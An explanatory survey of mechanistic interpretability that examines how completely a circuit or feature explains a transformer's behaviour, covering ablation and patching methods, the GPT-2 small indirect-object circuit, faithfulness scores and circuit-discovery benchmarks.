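# How completely a single circuit or feature explains a neural network's behaviour

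## What is claimed when one mechanism is said to explain a behaviour?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers examine a network's internal signals and weights as well as its outputs. Designers choose the training procedure, but training sets the weights, often billions of them, and nobody knows in advance what calculation the network will perform. Researchers often pick out one small part of a trained network and report that it is responsible for a behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, closing a quotation mark in computer code or refusing a harmful request. The part may be a circuit, meaning a set of components and the connections between them, or a feature, meaning a property the network represents internally.

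Reports that attribute a behaviour to one mechanism usually give a percentage and use a verb like "explains". That verb can mean several different things, and an experiment that supports one meaning may have no bearing on the others.

### The transformer as a graph

Nearly all the networks in question are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer receives text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would continue the text. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary", and a convenient measure of the behaviour is the logit difference, which is the logit of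 "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

At each token position the network keeps a long list of numbers, to which one layer after another adds. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all the layers communicate through it. Two kinds of component read from the stream and add their results back to it. Attention heads carry information from one token position to another. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) transform the numbers at each position separately. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the stream after layer $L$ is

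$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ encodes the input tokens and $\text{Attn}_k$ is itself the sum of what the separate heads in layer $k$ produce. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads. A final linear map turns the finished total into logits.

Because everything is a sum, one can redraw the network as a graph whose nodes are the heads and MLP layers, with an edge from each component to every later one that reads its output. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) define a circuit as any part of this graph that connects input to output, and its complement as the remaining edges and their nodes. They define a task, here called a behaviour, as a set of inputs together with a score. Wang and colleagues use "circuit" more strongly, for a subgraph that is responsible for some behaviour,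 so the word itself assumes responsibility. The weaker usage is safer because it leaves responsibility to be tested. Even then, the circuit one discovers varies with how one draws the graph, selects edges and measures success, as Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

Features need a different description, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations (the network's internal signals) that both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. Researchers usually take this structure to be a direction, a fixed list of numbers $\phi$ with the same length as the activation $h$. The product $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to $h$,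 or subtracting one, should push the output one way or the other. In the example sentence, some direction might stand for "John has already appeared". Finding a direction that works does not show that it is the only one. For example, Barez and colleagues say that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing may be one of several structures involved in refusal.

### Switching a part off

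Researchers use ablation to find out what depends on a component. They overwrite the component's output while the network runs and see how the score changes. This always requires a replacement value, because later components will still receive some input in its place.

Suppose one attention head copies "Mary" to the end of the sentence. Zero ablation replaces its output with zeros. Wang and colleagues object that zero is arbitrary, since later components may rely on the head's average output as a fixed offset, so the network can break for reasons unrelated to names. They used mean ablation, which substitutes the head's average output over a reference set of sentences. Averaging over many names keeps the information that a name belongs here but removes which name it is. Resampling ablation substitutes the head's actual output on another input, such as the same sentence with three unrelated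 names. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write that mean and resampling ablation both delete whatever varies across the reference sentences and preserve whatever is constant. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer resampling, arguing that zeros and averages both take the network too far from any state it could actually be in.

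Resampling is a form of activation patching, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes in detail. The experimenter runs the network on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a second prompt while replacing selected activations with the saved ones, and compares the outputs. If the prompts differ only in the names, patching finds the parts that deal with names. It misses any component that responds identically to both prompts, however much the behaviour depends on it.

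The procedure works in two directions. Noising puts activations from an altered prompt into a run on the original prompt and shows which replacements break the behaviour. Denoising puts activations from the original prompt into a run on the altered prompt and shows which replacements restore it.

### Four claims

The weakest claim is that a component affects the behaviour, meaning that changing the component changes the score used to measure the behaviour. Many components pass this test, some with tiny effects.

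Necessity is stronger. It holds when the behaviour fails without the part. Sufficiency holds when the part produces the behaviour alone, with its complement ablated. Barez and colleagues turn both into scores. With $M$ for the average score on the behaviour and $S$ for the circuit,

$$\text{Necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(S\ \text{ablated})}{M(\text{intact})}, \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{complement ablated})}{M(\text{intact})}.$$

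To call an explanation complete is to claim that nothing else contributes to the behaviour. Wang and colleagues define a complete circuit as one that contains all the nodes the network uses for the task. They test this by removing the same components from the circuit and from the whole network. If the circuit is complete, the two should still behave alike, whichever components are removed.

Terms such as "completeness" change meaning from paper to paper, so a measure's formula is a better guide than its name. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) measures necessity under the name "completeness", reporting the share of the right answer's probability that remains after the circuit is removed, with zero as the perfect score. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, adopt a similar measure, partly because the original test requires trying so many different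 removals. Barez and colleagues use "completeness" for how much of the behaviour the identified components account for.

"Sufficient" is ambiguous too. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. A head copies "Nobel" to the next position, then a neuron combines the two words and promotes "Prize". If we run the model on random words and patch in only the neuron's output from the original prompt, the model predicts "Prize" again. The neuron is sufficient to restore the behaviour, but it could not have produced the behaviour alone, because the patched value depends on what the head copied. The formula above sets a stricter test of sufficiency.

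### A network with two paths

A circuit can score perfectly on necessity and sufficiency and still be incomplete. For example, a network might have three components, A, B and C. On the sentence about Mary and John, A detects that "John" is repeated and outputs 1. B detects the same thing by another route and also outputs 1. C takes the larger of the two values, multiplies it by 4 and adds the result to the logit difference. Ablation here means setting an output to zero. A researcher proposes that the circuit consists of A and C.

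| Components ablated | Logit difference | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | The intact network |
| B | 4 | The circuit alone: sufficiency is 4/4 = 1 |
| A and C | 0 | The network without the circuit: necessity is 1 − 0/4 = 1 |
| A | 4 | The whole network after losing A |
| A and B | 0 | The circuit alone after losing A |

Both scores are perfect, but the account leaves out half of the detection. The proposed circuit passes the necessity test only because both paths run through C. The last two rows show that without A, the network still outputs "Mary" but the proposed circuit does not. A circuit made of B and C would have scored just as well.

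A and B send the same signal on every run, so there is no reason to call either one a spare that contributes nothing while the other works. Philosophers of causation call this overdetermination, and Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that it leads researchers to miss real causes systematically. In the toy network, ablating A alone changes nothing, so A fails the test for even the weakest claim. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, makes the same point about features. Redundant pathways can make a feature dispensable under ablation even though the network uses it. The survey concludes that necessity and sufficiency hold only relative to the interventions and contexts tested.

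If C instead takes the smaller of the two values, so that both are required, the circuit of A and C has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0. If C adds 3 for A and 1 for B, necessity is still 1 and sufficiency is 0.75, so the two scores are not shares of one whole. Chen and colleagues call these three arrangements OR, AND and ADDER gates. They show that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness (the closest match between the circuit alone and the whole network) keeps only one edge from each OR gate. A search that rewards small circuits will therefore tend to drop the second path.

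Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half can be read as stronger than the experiments behind them. The errors they list include claiming to have found "the circuit" when the evidence supports only "a circuit", and claiming necessity when it supports only sufficiency. They graded claims largely by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which researchers may use loosely, so the figure does not show that half the findings are wrong.

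### What an explanation leaves out

The remainder of an explanation can lie in three places, and a good score may concern only one of them.

Some of it is outside the circuit, in the complement, as B is in the toy network. Ablating the complement is the usual way to look for such parts, but that test missed B.

Some of the unexplained remainder is inside the circuit. A circuit shows where a calculation happens, but a human account of it, such as "this head copies the name", may describe only part of what the head writes into the residual stream. The circuit's score includes the effect of everything the head writes. Components that the experimenter never ablates raise the same problem. Wang and colleagues looked for a circuit of attention heads and left the MLP layers running. They found that GPT-2 small could still do the task after losing any single MLP layer except the first, but not after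 losing all the later ones together. Their circuit's score therefore includes work by components that they had not explained. Adding components to a circuit can reduce the remainder outside it but increase the remainder inside. In the extreme case, the circuit is the whole network, which is perfectly sufficient and leaves nothing outside but explains nothing.

The rest of the behaviour occurs on inputs that nobody tested. Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results don't show how a model behaves outside the prompts used, so a circuit that passes on 15 templates might be one of several that the model uses to identify indirect objects in general.

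### Ninety per cent of what?

Barez and colleagues write that a circuit "typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance". As it stands the range cannot be checked, because it comes with no behaviour, no measure and no baseline. All three matter a good deal. Suppose that on every test sentence the intact network has a logit difference of 4, and the circuit alone has 3. Take the explained share to be the circuit's score minus a baseline, divided by the full network's score minus the same baseline. This one experiment then yields any of the following:

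| Measure | Baseline | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 0 | 75% |
| Logit difference | 2, if that is what remains with every head ablated | 50% |
| Probability of "Mary" when the choice is between the two names | 0 | 97% |
| The same probability | 0.5, a coin toss | 94% |
| Proportion of sentences on which "Mary" beats "John" | 0 | 100% |

These figures are all valid. Measuring a different behaviour, such as predicting the whole sentence instead of choosing between two names, would produce more.

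Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) make a claim that does fill in the blanks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they report that small transformers trained on Python code, with most of the weights held at zero, contain circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for simple tasks. One of these circuits, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, decides whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. The behaviour is that choice, on a stated set of examples. The measure is prediction error on the task, and the search that found the circuits had a target error of 0.15. Deleting a node means setting it to its mean value over the training data. The circuits still perform their tasks when everything else is deleted, and performance collapses when only the circuits are deleted. These results are good evidence for two of the four claims, but both tests could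 miss a second path like B.

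## How is a circuit's share of a behaviour measured?

Researchers usually measure a circuit's share of a behaviour by ablating everything outside the circuit and comparing the remaining score with the whole network's. Wang and colleagues did this for name completion in GPT-2 small and found that the circuit kept 87 per cent of the score. Their study is a good example because they worked out the circuit head by head, showed their arithmetic, and reported several results that the 87 per cent does not cover.

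### The task and the proposed circuit

Wang and colleagues call the behaviour indirect object identification. Each sentence names two people and then repeats one of them as the giver, as in the Mary and John example. The network should continue with the name that appeared only once. The 15 templates draw on 100 first names and short lists of places and objects. The templates come in both name orders, so a network that always picked the first name would fail half the time.

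Three steps suffice to solve the task:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

The researchers propose that 26 of the network's 144 attention heads carry out these steps. A head gives each token so far a weight and copies information mainly from the tokens with high weights. It is said to "attend to" those tokens. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero. The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John.

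| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy "John" to the position just after it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Use that copy to detect the repeat by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
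| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Do the same with the opposite sign, which lowers that name's score |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Make up for the name movers when those are ablated |

### Tracing the heads back from the output

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. They wanted to know which heads act on the output directly. Ordinary patching cannot show this, because a change to one head also changes the input of every later head. They therefore introduced path patching, which isolates the route from one sending head to one receiver, such as the final logits:

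1. Run the network on the original sentence and on the same sentence with three unrelated names. Save every head's output from both runs.
2. Run the original sentence again, giving the sender its output from the three-name sentence and holding every other head at its original output. The change can now reach the receiver only directly or through MLP layers. Record what arrives there.
3. Run the original sentence once more, set the receiver's input to the recorded value, and let everything after it recompute. The fall in the logit difference measures how much the route matters.

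Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, with the logits as the receiver, greatly reduced the logit difference. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference instead. They speculate that these negative heads make the prediction less confident, which would limit the loss from confident mistakes.

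The next receivers were the name movers' queries. An attention head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key at each position so far, and then moves values from the positions that match. Path patching showed that four heads in layers 7 and 8 shape the name movers' queries. Patching these four together made the name movers attend more to "John". Further path patching showed that the duplicate token and induction heads affect the four heads through their values, and that the previous token heads affect the induction heads through their keys.

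These experiments also refined the second step of the algorithm. The S-inhibition heads might steer the name movers away from the word "John", or away from the position where "John" first stood. Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with different names, swapped positions or both, and found that the logit difference was roughly

$$2.31\,P + 0.99\,T,$$

where $P$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $T$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the original name, an unrelated name or the other name in the sentence. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name itself. With both signals inverted, the network preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". This is evidence about what the heads compute, which no faithfulness score can supply.

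### The sum behind the 87 per cent

Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when the circuit $C$ runs normally and all heads outside it output their means, and let $F(M)$ be the average for the whole network. Wang and colleagues define faithfulness as the gap between the two, so a perfect circuit scores zero:

$$|F(M) - F(C)| = 0.46, \qquad F(M) = 3.56, \qquad 1 - \frac{0.46}{3.56} \approx 0.87.$$

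Dividing by 3.56 makes a logit difference of zero, meaning no preference between the two names, the point at which a circuit explains nothing.

A circuit's share can exceed 100 per cent, so a share of 87 per cent does not mean that 13 per cent of the behaviour is still to be found. An appendix table lists the circuit's score after various further removals. Removing the two negative name movers raises the score to 4.07, which is 114 per cent of the network's score. The same table implies a score of 2.62 for the circuit with nothing removed, which would make its share 74 per cent rather than the 87 per cent given elsewhere in the paper.

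Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the negative and backup heads and a few others. Its gap was only 0.1, or about 3 per cent of 3.56. By faithfulness alone, this circuit is a better explanation than the larger one, with half as many heads. The researchers justify the larger circuit with their test of completeness.

### What the figure leaves out

Part of the task is predicting that a name comes next. Wang and colleagues replaced the ablated heads' outputs with averages over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so those heads still carry that information. They did this to isolate how the network picks between the names, so the 87 per cent covers only that part of the task.

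The MLP layers, which kept running throughout the faithfulness test, are a bigger omission. In a separate test, the researchers ablated every MLP layer except the first, and the logit difference fell from 3.56 to −1.1, which means the network now gave the wrong name the higher logit. More accurately, the 26 heads and all the MLP layers together recover 87 per cent of the logit difference, and the researchers explain only the heads.

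The logit difference covers only part of the prediction. GPT-2 small scores the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, but gives the right name an average probability of only 49 per cent. At a logit difference of 3.56, "Mary" is about 35 times as likely as "John", so nearly all of the other 51 per cent goes to words that are neither name. A circuit could get the probabilities of those words completely wrong and still have perfect faithfulness.

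Finally, $F$ is an average, so a sentence on which the circuit overshoots can cancel one on which it falls short. Averages can also hide failures of the network itself. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran GPT-2 small on 300 such sentences, and the first word it produced was the right name in 79.7 per cent of them. It failed on 42 of the 45 sentences in which the object changing hands was "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. The failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75 and 93 per cent across five random draws of the sentences. Researchers had treated the objects as interchangeable filler. If a circuit's share also depends on the object, a single average over all the sentences would not show it.

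The circuit helped Wang and colleagues predict one kind of failure. If the network works by detecting duplicates, repeating "Mary" should make it favour the wrong name more often. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the share of cases in which the network gave the wrong name a higher probability rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. When they mentioned "John" a third time instead, the share was 0.4 per cent. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, but the result supports their account on sentences they had not used to develop it.

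### From a score to a search

Once a circuit has a score, a computer can look for the smallest circuit that keeps the score high. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced an algorithm called ACDC that does this. It starts with the whole graph and works from the output back to the input. At each component, it tries replacing the signal on each incoming edge with the value from an altered sentence. If $G$ is the full network, $H$ is what remains of the graph and $e$ is the edge under test, ACDC deletes the edge for good when

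$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau.$$

The KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far one set of next-token probabilities departs from another, and the threshold $\tau$ sets how much divergence is acceptable. Unlike the logit difference, which compares only the two names, the divergence covers every token in the vocabulary.

GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and ACDC traced this behaviour to 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. ACDC did less well on identifying indirect objects. With the logit difference as its target, it missed the negative name movers, because deleting a head that lowers the score counts as an improvement. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds. Results also varied with the choice of altered sentences. The hand-found circuits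 used to judge ACDC are also not fully reliable, because they probably contain superfluous edges and lack important ones.

ACDC has to run the network again for every edge it tests, which becomes expensive in large models. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients. If an edge runs from component $u$ to component $v$, and $u$ outputs $z_u$ on the original sentence and $z'_u$ on the altered one, the estimated change in the loss $L$ (the score with its sign reversed) is

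$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L.$$

The estimate is the size of the change multiplied by the slope of the loss at the original sentence. If the loss is flat there, an edge can matter a great deal and still score near zero. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, reduce this problem by averaging the slope over several blends of the two sentences (five in their experiments). They call the method edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG.

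They then searched explicitly for faithful circuits, aiming to keep at least 85 per cent of the network's performance with 1 to 2 per cent of its edges. Their normalised score is $(m - b')/(b - b')$, where $m$ is the circuit's performance, and $b$ and $b'$ are the whole network's performance on the original and altered sentences. On indirect objects, both gradient methods levelled off near 0.6, while circuits built from exact patching of each edge passed 0.8. This gap appeared only when the search ranked edges by logit difference, not by KL divergence. On subject–verb agreement, the simpler gradient method's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because the method undervalued the edge from the input to the first MLP layer.

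*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) uses faithfulness as the reward for a learning system. The score is $1 - \text{KL}/\text{KL}_{\text{cut}}$, where $\text{KL}_{\text{cut}}$ is the divergence with every edge cut. Khadka trained one policy to prune circuits for twelve behaviours, then tested it on seven new ones. After brief extra training, the policy returned circuits of 290 to 700 edges that scored between 0.89 and 0.995. A system trained on a score may learn to exploit it, so Khadka also checked that the behaviours collapsed without the circuits and that random circuits of equal size failed. The policy does not match a separate search for each behaviour on circuit size or compute.

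### Where the methods stand

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark that compares search methods on four language models. They score each circuit $C$ with the same ratio as Hanna and colleagues, here written $f(C)$, and measure performance by the logit difference. Each method has to supply circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the network. The benchmark then summarises the scores in two ways, with $k$ as the circuit's size:

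$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is higher when a circuit includes components that help the network give the right answer. CMD, the circuit–model distance, increases with any departure from the network's own behaviour, so zero is best. On the task of identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 small, circuits found by EAP-IG had a CMD of 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. CMD is higher on harder tasks. On difficult school science questions, the lowest CMD that any method achieved for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was 0.18.

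Other researchers soon improved on these results. The *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, singled out two strategies, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) accounts for curvature as well as slope in the gradient estimate. This gave a higher CPR and a lower CMD than the older gradient methods in five of six settings. The uncorrected estimate had undervalued head 4.11, one of the previous token heads mentioned above, by a factor of 4.4.

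*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) made the largest improvement, by training a ranking of components directly on how well circuits of randomly chosen sizes perform. Its method has the highest average CPR in the official table, 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. A circuit that matched the network at every size would score 1, so these circuits favour the right answer several times more strongly than the network does, much as the indirect-object circuit reached 114 per cent without its negative heads.

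Arora and colleagues acknowledge the measure's weaknesses. The logit difference has no upper limit, so a very high score at one circuit size can outweigh failures at others. Large circuits also dominate the total. Half of the range lies between 50 and 100 per cent of the network, and even a random ranking scores about 0.25 there because the complete network matches itself. The range of 1 to 2 per cent that Hanna and colleagues aimed for carries one hundredth of the weight.

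Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, compared the Matryoshka circuits with those from their own method on twelve combinations of model and task. The Matryoshka circuits had the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot. They did worse on CMD, with an average distance of about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for the new method. That is also worse than the 0.68 to 0.75 that Mueller and colleagues recorded for random circuits, although the random circuits consisted of edges and the Matryoshka circuits of whole components. Matryoshka scored higher again when Vaidyanathan and colleagues capped the score at 1 and gave small circuits more weight, because its circuits recover the behaviour at smaller sizes. CMD seems the better guide to how much of a behaviour a circuit explains, since a circuit that exaggerates a behaviour fivefold has not reproduced it.

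None of these scores shows whether a method has found the right circuit, because nobody knows the right circuit in an ordinary language model. Mueller and colleagues therefore trained a network to solve the indirect-object task with a circuit they had specified in advance. They measured how often a method ranks an edge from that circuit above an edge from outside it, where guessing would give 0.5. The best method, a variant of EAP-IG, scored 0.81. Exact patching of every edge, which had the lowest CMD on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, scored 0.28. The researchers suggest that running it on fewer examples may have lowered its score, and that testing edges one at a time may poorly predict the effect of removing many at once.

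## How much does the share depend on how the rest of the network is switched off?

The measured share of a network's behaviour that a circuit explains depends on the test as well as the circuit. Wang and colleagues got 87 per cent using one of many reasonable procedures. When Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with other procedures, some gave lower scores and others gave typical scores well above 100 per cent.

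### Six choices

Miller and colleagues break an ablation test into six choices. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared used the same six choices.

| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLP layers, neurons, features | Heads |
| Type of component | Nodes, edges, whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, random noise, mean, resampled | Mean |
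| Token positions | All, or those the circuit specifies | Those specified |
| Direction | Remove the original signal, or restore it to an altered run | Remove |
| Set | The circuit or its complement | Complement |

The score can depend on how finely the experimenter divides the network into parts. Niels and Iván, two researchers on the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, give a toy example in which one component does the whole task and two others always output −1 and +1, which cancel in the network's sum. Zeroing the pair as a single node changes nothing. If they are separate nodes and the circuit includes only the +1 node from the pair, zeroing the −1 node makes the sum off by one, so the circuit fails. Resampling would have left both constants unchanged, so the same circuit would have scored perfectly.

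Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, whereas ablating an edge changes what only one component receives. Ablating whole paths is even more precise, but often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. A circuit can also specify the words at which each head matters, and researchers can test it with or without that restriction.

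The direction of an intervention is either noising, which removes the original signal, or denoising, which restores it. An experimenter can do either to the circuit or to its complement, the rest of the network. Noising the complement and denoising the circuit both test whether the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour. Denoising the circuit is the looser test, because the restored signal can then travel onward through connections outside the circuit.

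### The indirect-object circuit again

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of heads with specific connections between them, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. This left every connection between the chosen heads intact, including those that weren't part of their explanation. Miller and colleagues kept only the specified connections, and the scores rose even though less of the network was left intact. When they also restricted those connections to the specified token positions, the median score was well over 100 per cent. This version of the test matches the proposed explanation most closely, so the explanation seems to leave out connections that reduce the network's preference for the right name.

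Other changes also moved the score:

- Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation. The difference was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges.
- Ablating at every token position, without regard to the positions the circuit specifies, consistently gave lower scores.
- Sentences that name the giver first scored higher than sentences that name the recipient first.
- The score rose with the number of three-name sentences used to calculate the means. Wang and colleagues used about seven per template, so a larger set would probably have given them more than 87 per cent.

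*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) scored the hand-found circuit and three automatically discovered ones under three replacement rules. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full network's average logit difference, and 0 means it matches the result of ablating every component under the same rule. The replacement values in the last column are constants trained to keep the output close to the full network's. Edge Pruning is a search method that learns which edges to keep.

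| Circuit | Mean | Resampling | Trained constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand, 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning, 256 to 268 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

The hand-found circuit loses almost a third of its score when resampling replaces mean ablation. The ranking of the circuits also changes. Under mean ablation, the EAP-IG circuit comes closest to the network and the Edge Pruning circuits are furthest from it. Under resampling, the Edge Pruning circuits match the network almost exactly, and the hand-found circuit is furthest from it.

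Mean ablation and resampling can differ this much because resampling may add information as well as remove it. In another of Miller and colleagues' cases, the language model Pythia 2.8B has to recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. With every component set to its mean, the model is right about a third of the time, no better than guessing. With every component resampled, it is never right, because the replacement activations come from an athlete who plays a different sport. The proposed circuit also scores zero under resampling. The researchers who proposed it wanted to find where the model recalls the fact rather than isolate a complete circuit, so this score does not refute them. But it shows that a circuit may work when information is missing and still fail when the rest of the network supplies the wrong information.

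### Averages and single sentences

One more choice comes after the experiment is over. Let $F(x)$ be the circuit's logit difference on sentence $x$ and $M(x)$ the whole network's. Wang and colleagues averaged each over all the sentences and then divided. One could also divide for each sentence and then average:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[F(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[M(x)]} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{F(x)}{M(x)}\right].$$

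Two invented sentences are enough to separate them:

| | Network | Circuit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 75% |
| Sentence 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 300% |
| Average | 3.25 | 3.0 | 92% or 187.5% |

The circuit is far off on both sentences, overshooting by 1.0 on one and falling short by 1.5 on the other. These errors nearly cancel in the averages, so the ratio of the averages is 92 per cent, which looks good. The average of the ratios is 187.5 per cent.

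On the real sentences, Miller and colleagues also found that averaging the ratios gave substantially higher percentages. The percentages for single sentences varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands. Such figures arise easily when the network gives the right and wrong names almost equal logits. If the network's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit's share is 20,000 per cent. If the network gives the wrong name a slightly higher logit and the circuit favours the right one, the share is negative.

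The average of the ratios is a poor summary because a few sentences on which the network is undecided can dominate it. The ratio of the averages is more stable but hides errors that cancel out. The size of the gap on each sentence, $|F(x) - M(x)|$, avoids both problems. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit does the task faithfully on average but not on many individual sentences, and they urge researchers to report the worst case as well as the average.

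### Two correct circuits for one network

These results don't show whether one of the procedures is correct. To find out, Miller and colleagues studied networks whose mechanism they already knew. A compiler called Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, which carries out that program. One of these programs computes, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. For the input "y, x, z, x, w" it returns 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

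The network has an edge from its input to an attention head in the second layer. The head uses this edge only for the position of each character. Positions don't depend on what the characters are, so the signal is the same for every input.

Resampling replaces this signal with an identical one, so nothing changes and the edge seems unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the positions, so the calculation fails and the edge seems essential. Both results are accurate. The correct circuit includes the edge if working out positions is part of the task, but not if the task takes positions as given.

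This difference had already misled researchers. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy and colleagues ran three search algorithms on such networks, and none fully recovered the correct circuit. They had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation, while the algorithms searched by resampling or an approximation to it. Two also ablated nodes, although the correct circuit consisted of edges. When Miller and colleagues made the definition and the search match on both points, all three algorithms recovered the circuits perfectly.

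They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. For the sentence about Mary and John, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever determines that a name comes next, and mean ablation if the question is only which name to choose.

They also suggest that Wang and colleagues might have found a different algorithm with a different test. However, changing the test does not always change the mechanism found. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) looked for circuits that detect repeated sequences in ESM-3, a language model for proteins, using several ways of altering the input. The way the input was altered affected the size of the circuit needed for 85 per cent faithfulness more than it affected the mechanism.

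### Removing a few parts or nearly all of them

The replacement value matters less when an experimenter ablates the circuit than when they ablate everything else. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) ran both tests on a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small. For each prediction, one test replaced the neurons and attention channels that contributed most, and the other replaced everything except them.

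| Test | Zero | Mean | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the circuit: prediction changes | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Replace everything else: prediction survives | 33% | 5% | 3% |

The likely reason is that keeping only a small circuit means replacing nearly the whole network. Consistent with this, *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports that scores are more sensitive to the ablation method when more edges are ablated. Its circuits were built for resampling, and under mean ablation, two circuits for completing Python documentation, each from a different language model, scored 0.00, while a third scored 0.92.

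Studies that remove only small parts of a network have found less sensitivity to the ablation method. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) removed circuits for six tasks by zero ablation, and their conclusions held when they used mean ablation instead. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked attention heads in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, and the ranking was stable under zero, mean, resampled and random replacement.

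Oskin's figures show that zero ablation can be the most lenient test, even though it removes any help the circuit gets from the rest of the network. Much of what a network adds to the residual stream lowers the logit of the token it finally predicts. Zeroing everything outside the circuit removes those contributions, so the predicted token can end up with a higher logit than in the intact network. Oskin also reports that a direct search found eight components sufficient to produce a prediction. That search zeroed everything else at the same position, so the same effect may partly explain its result.

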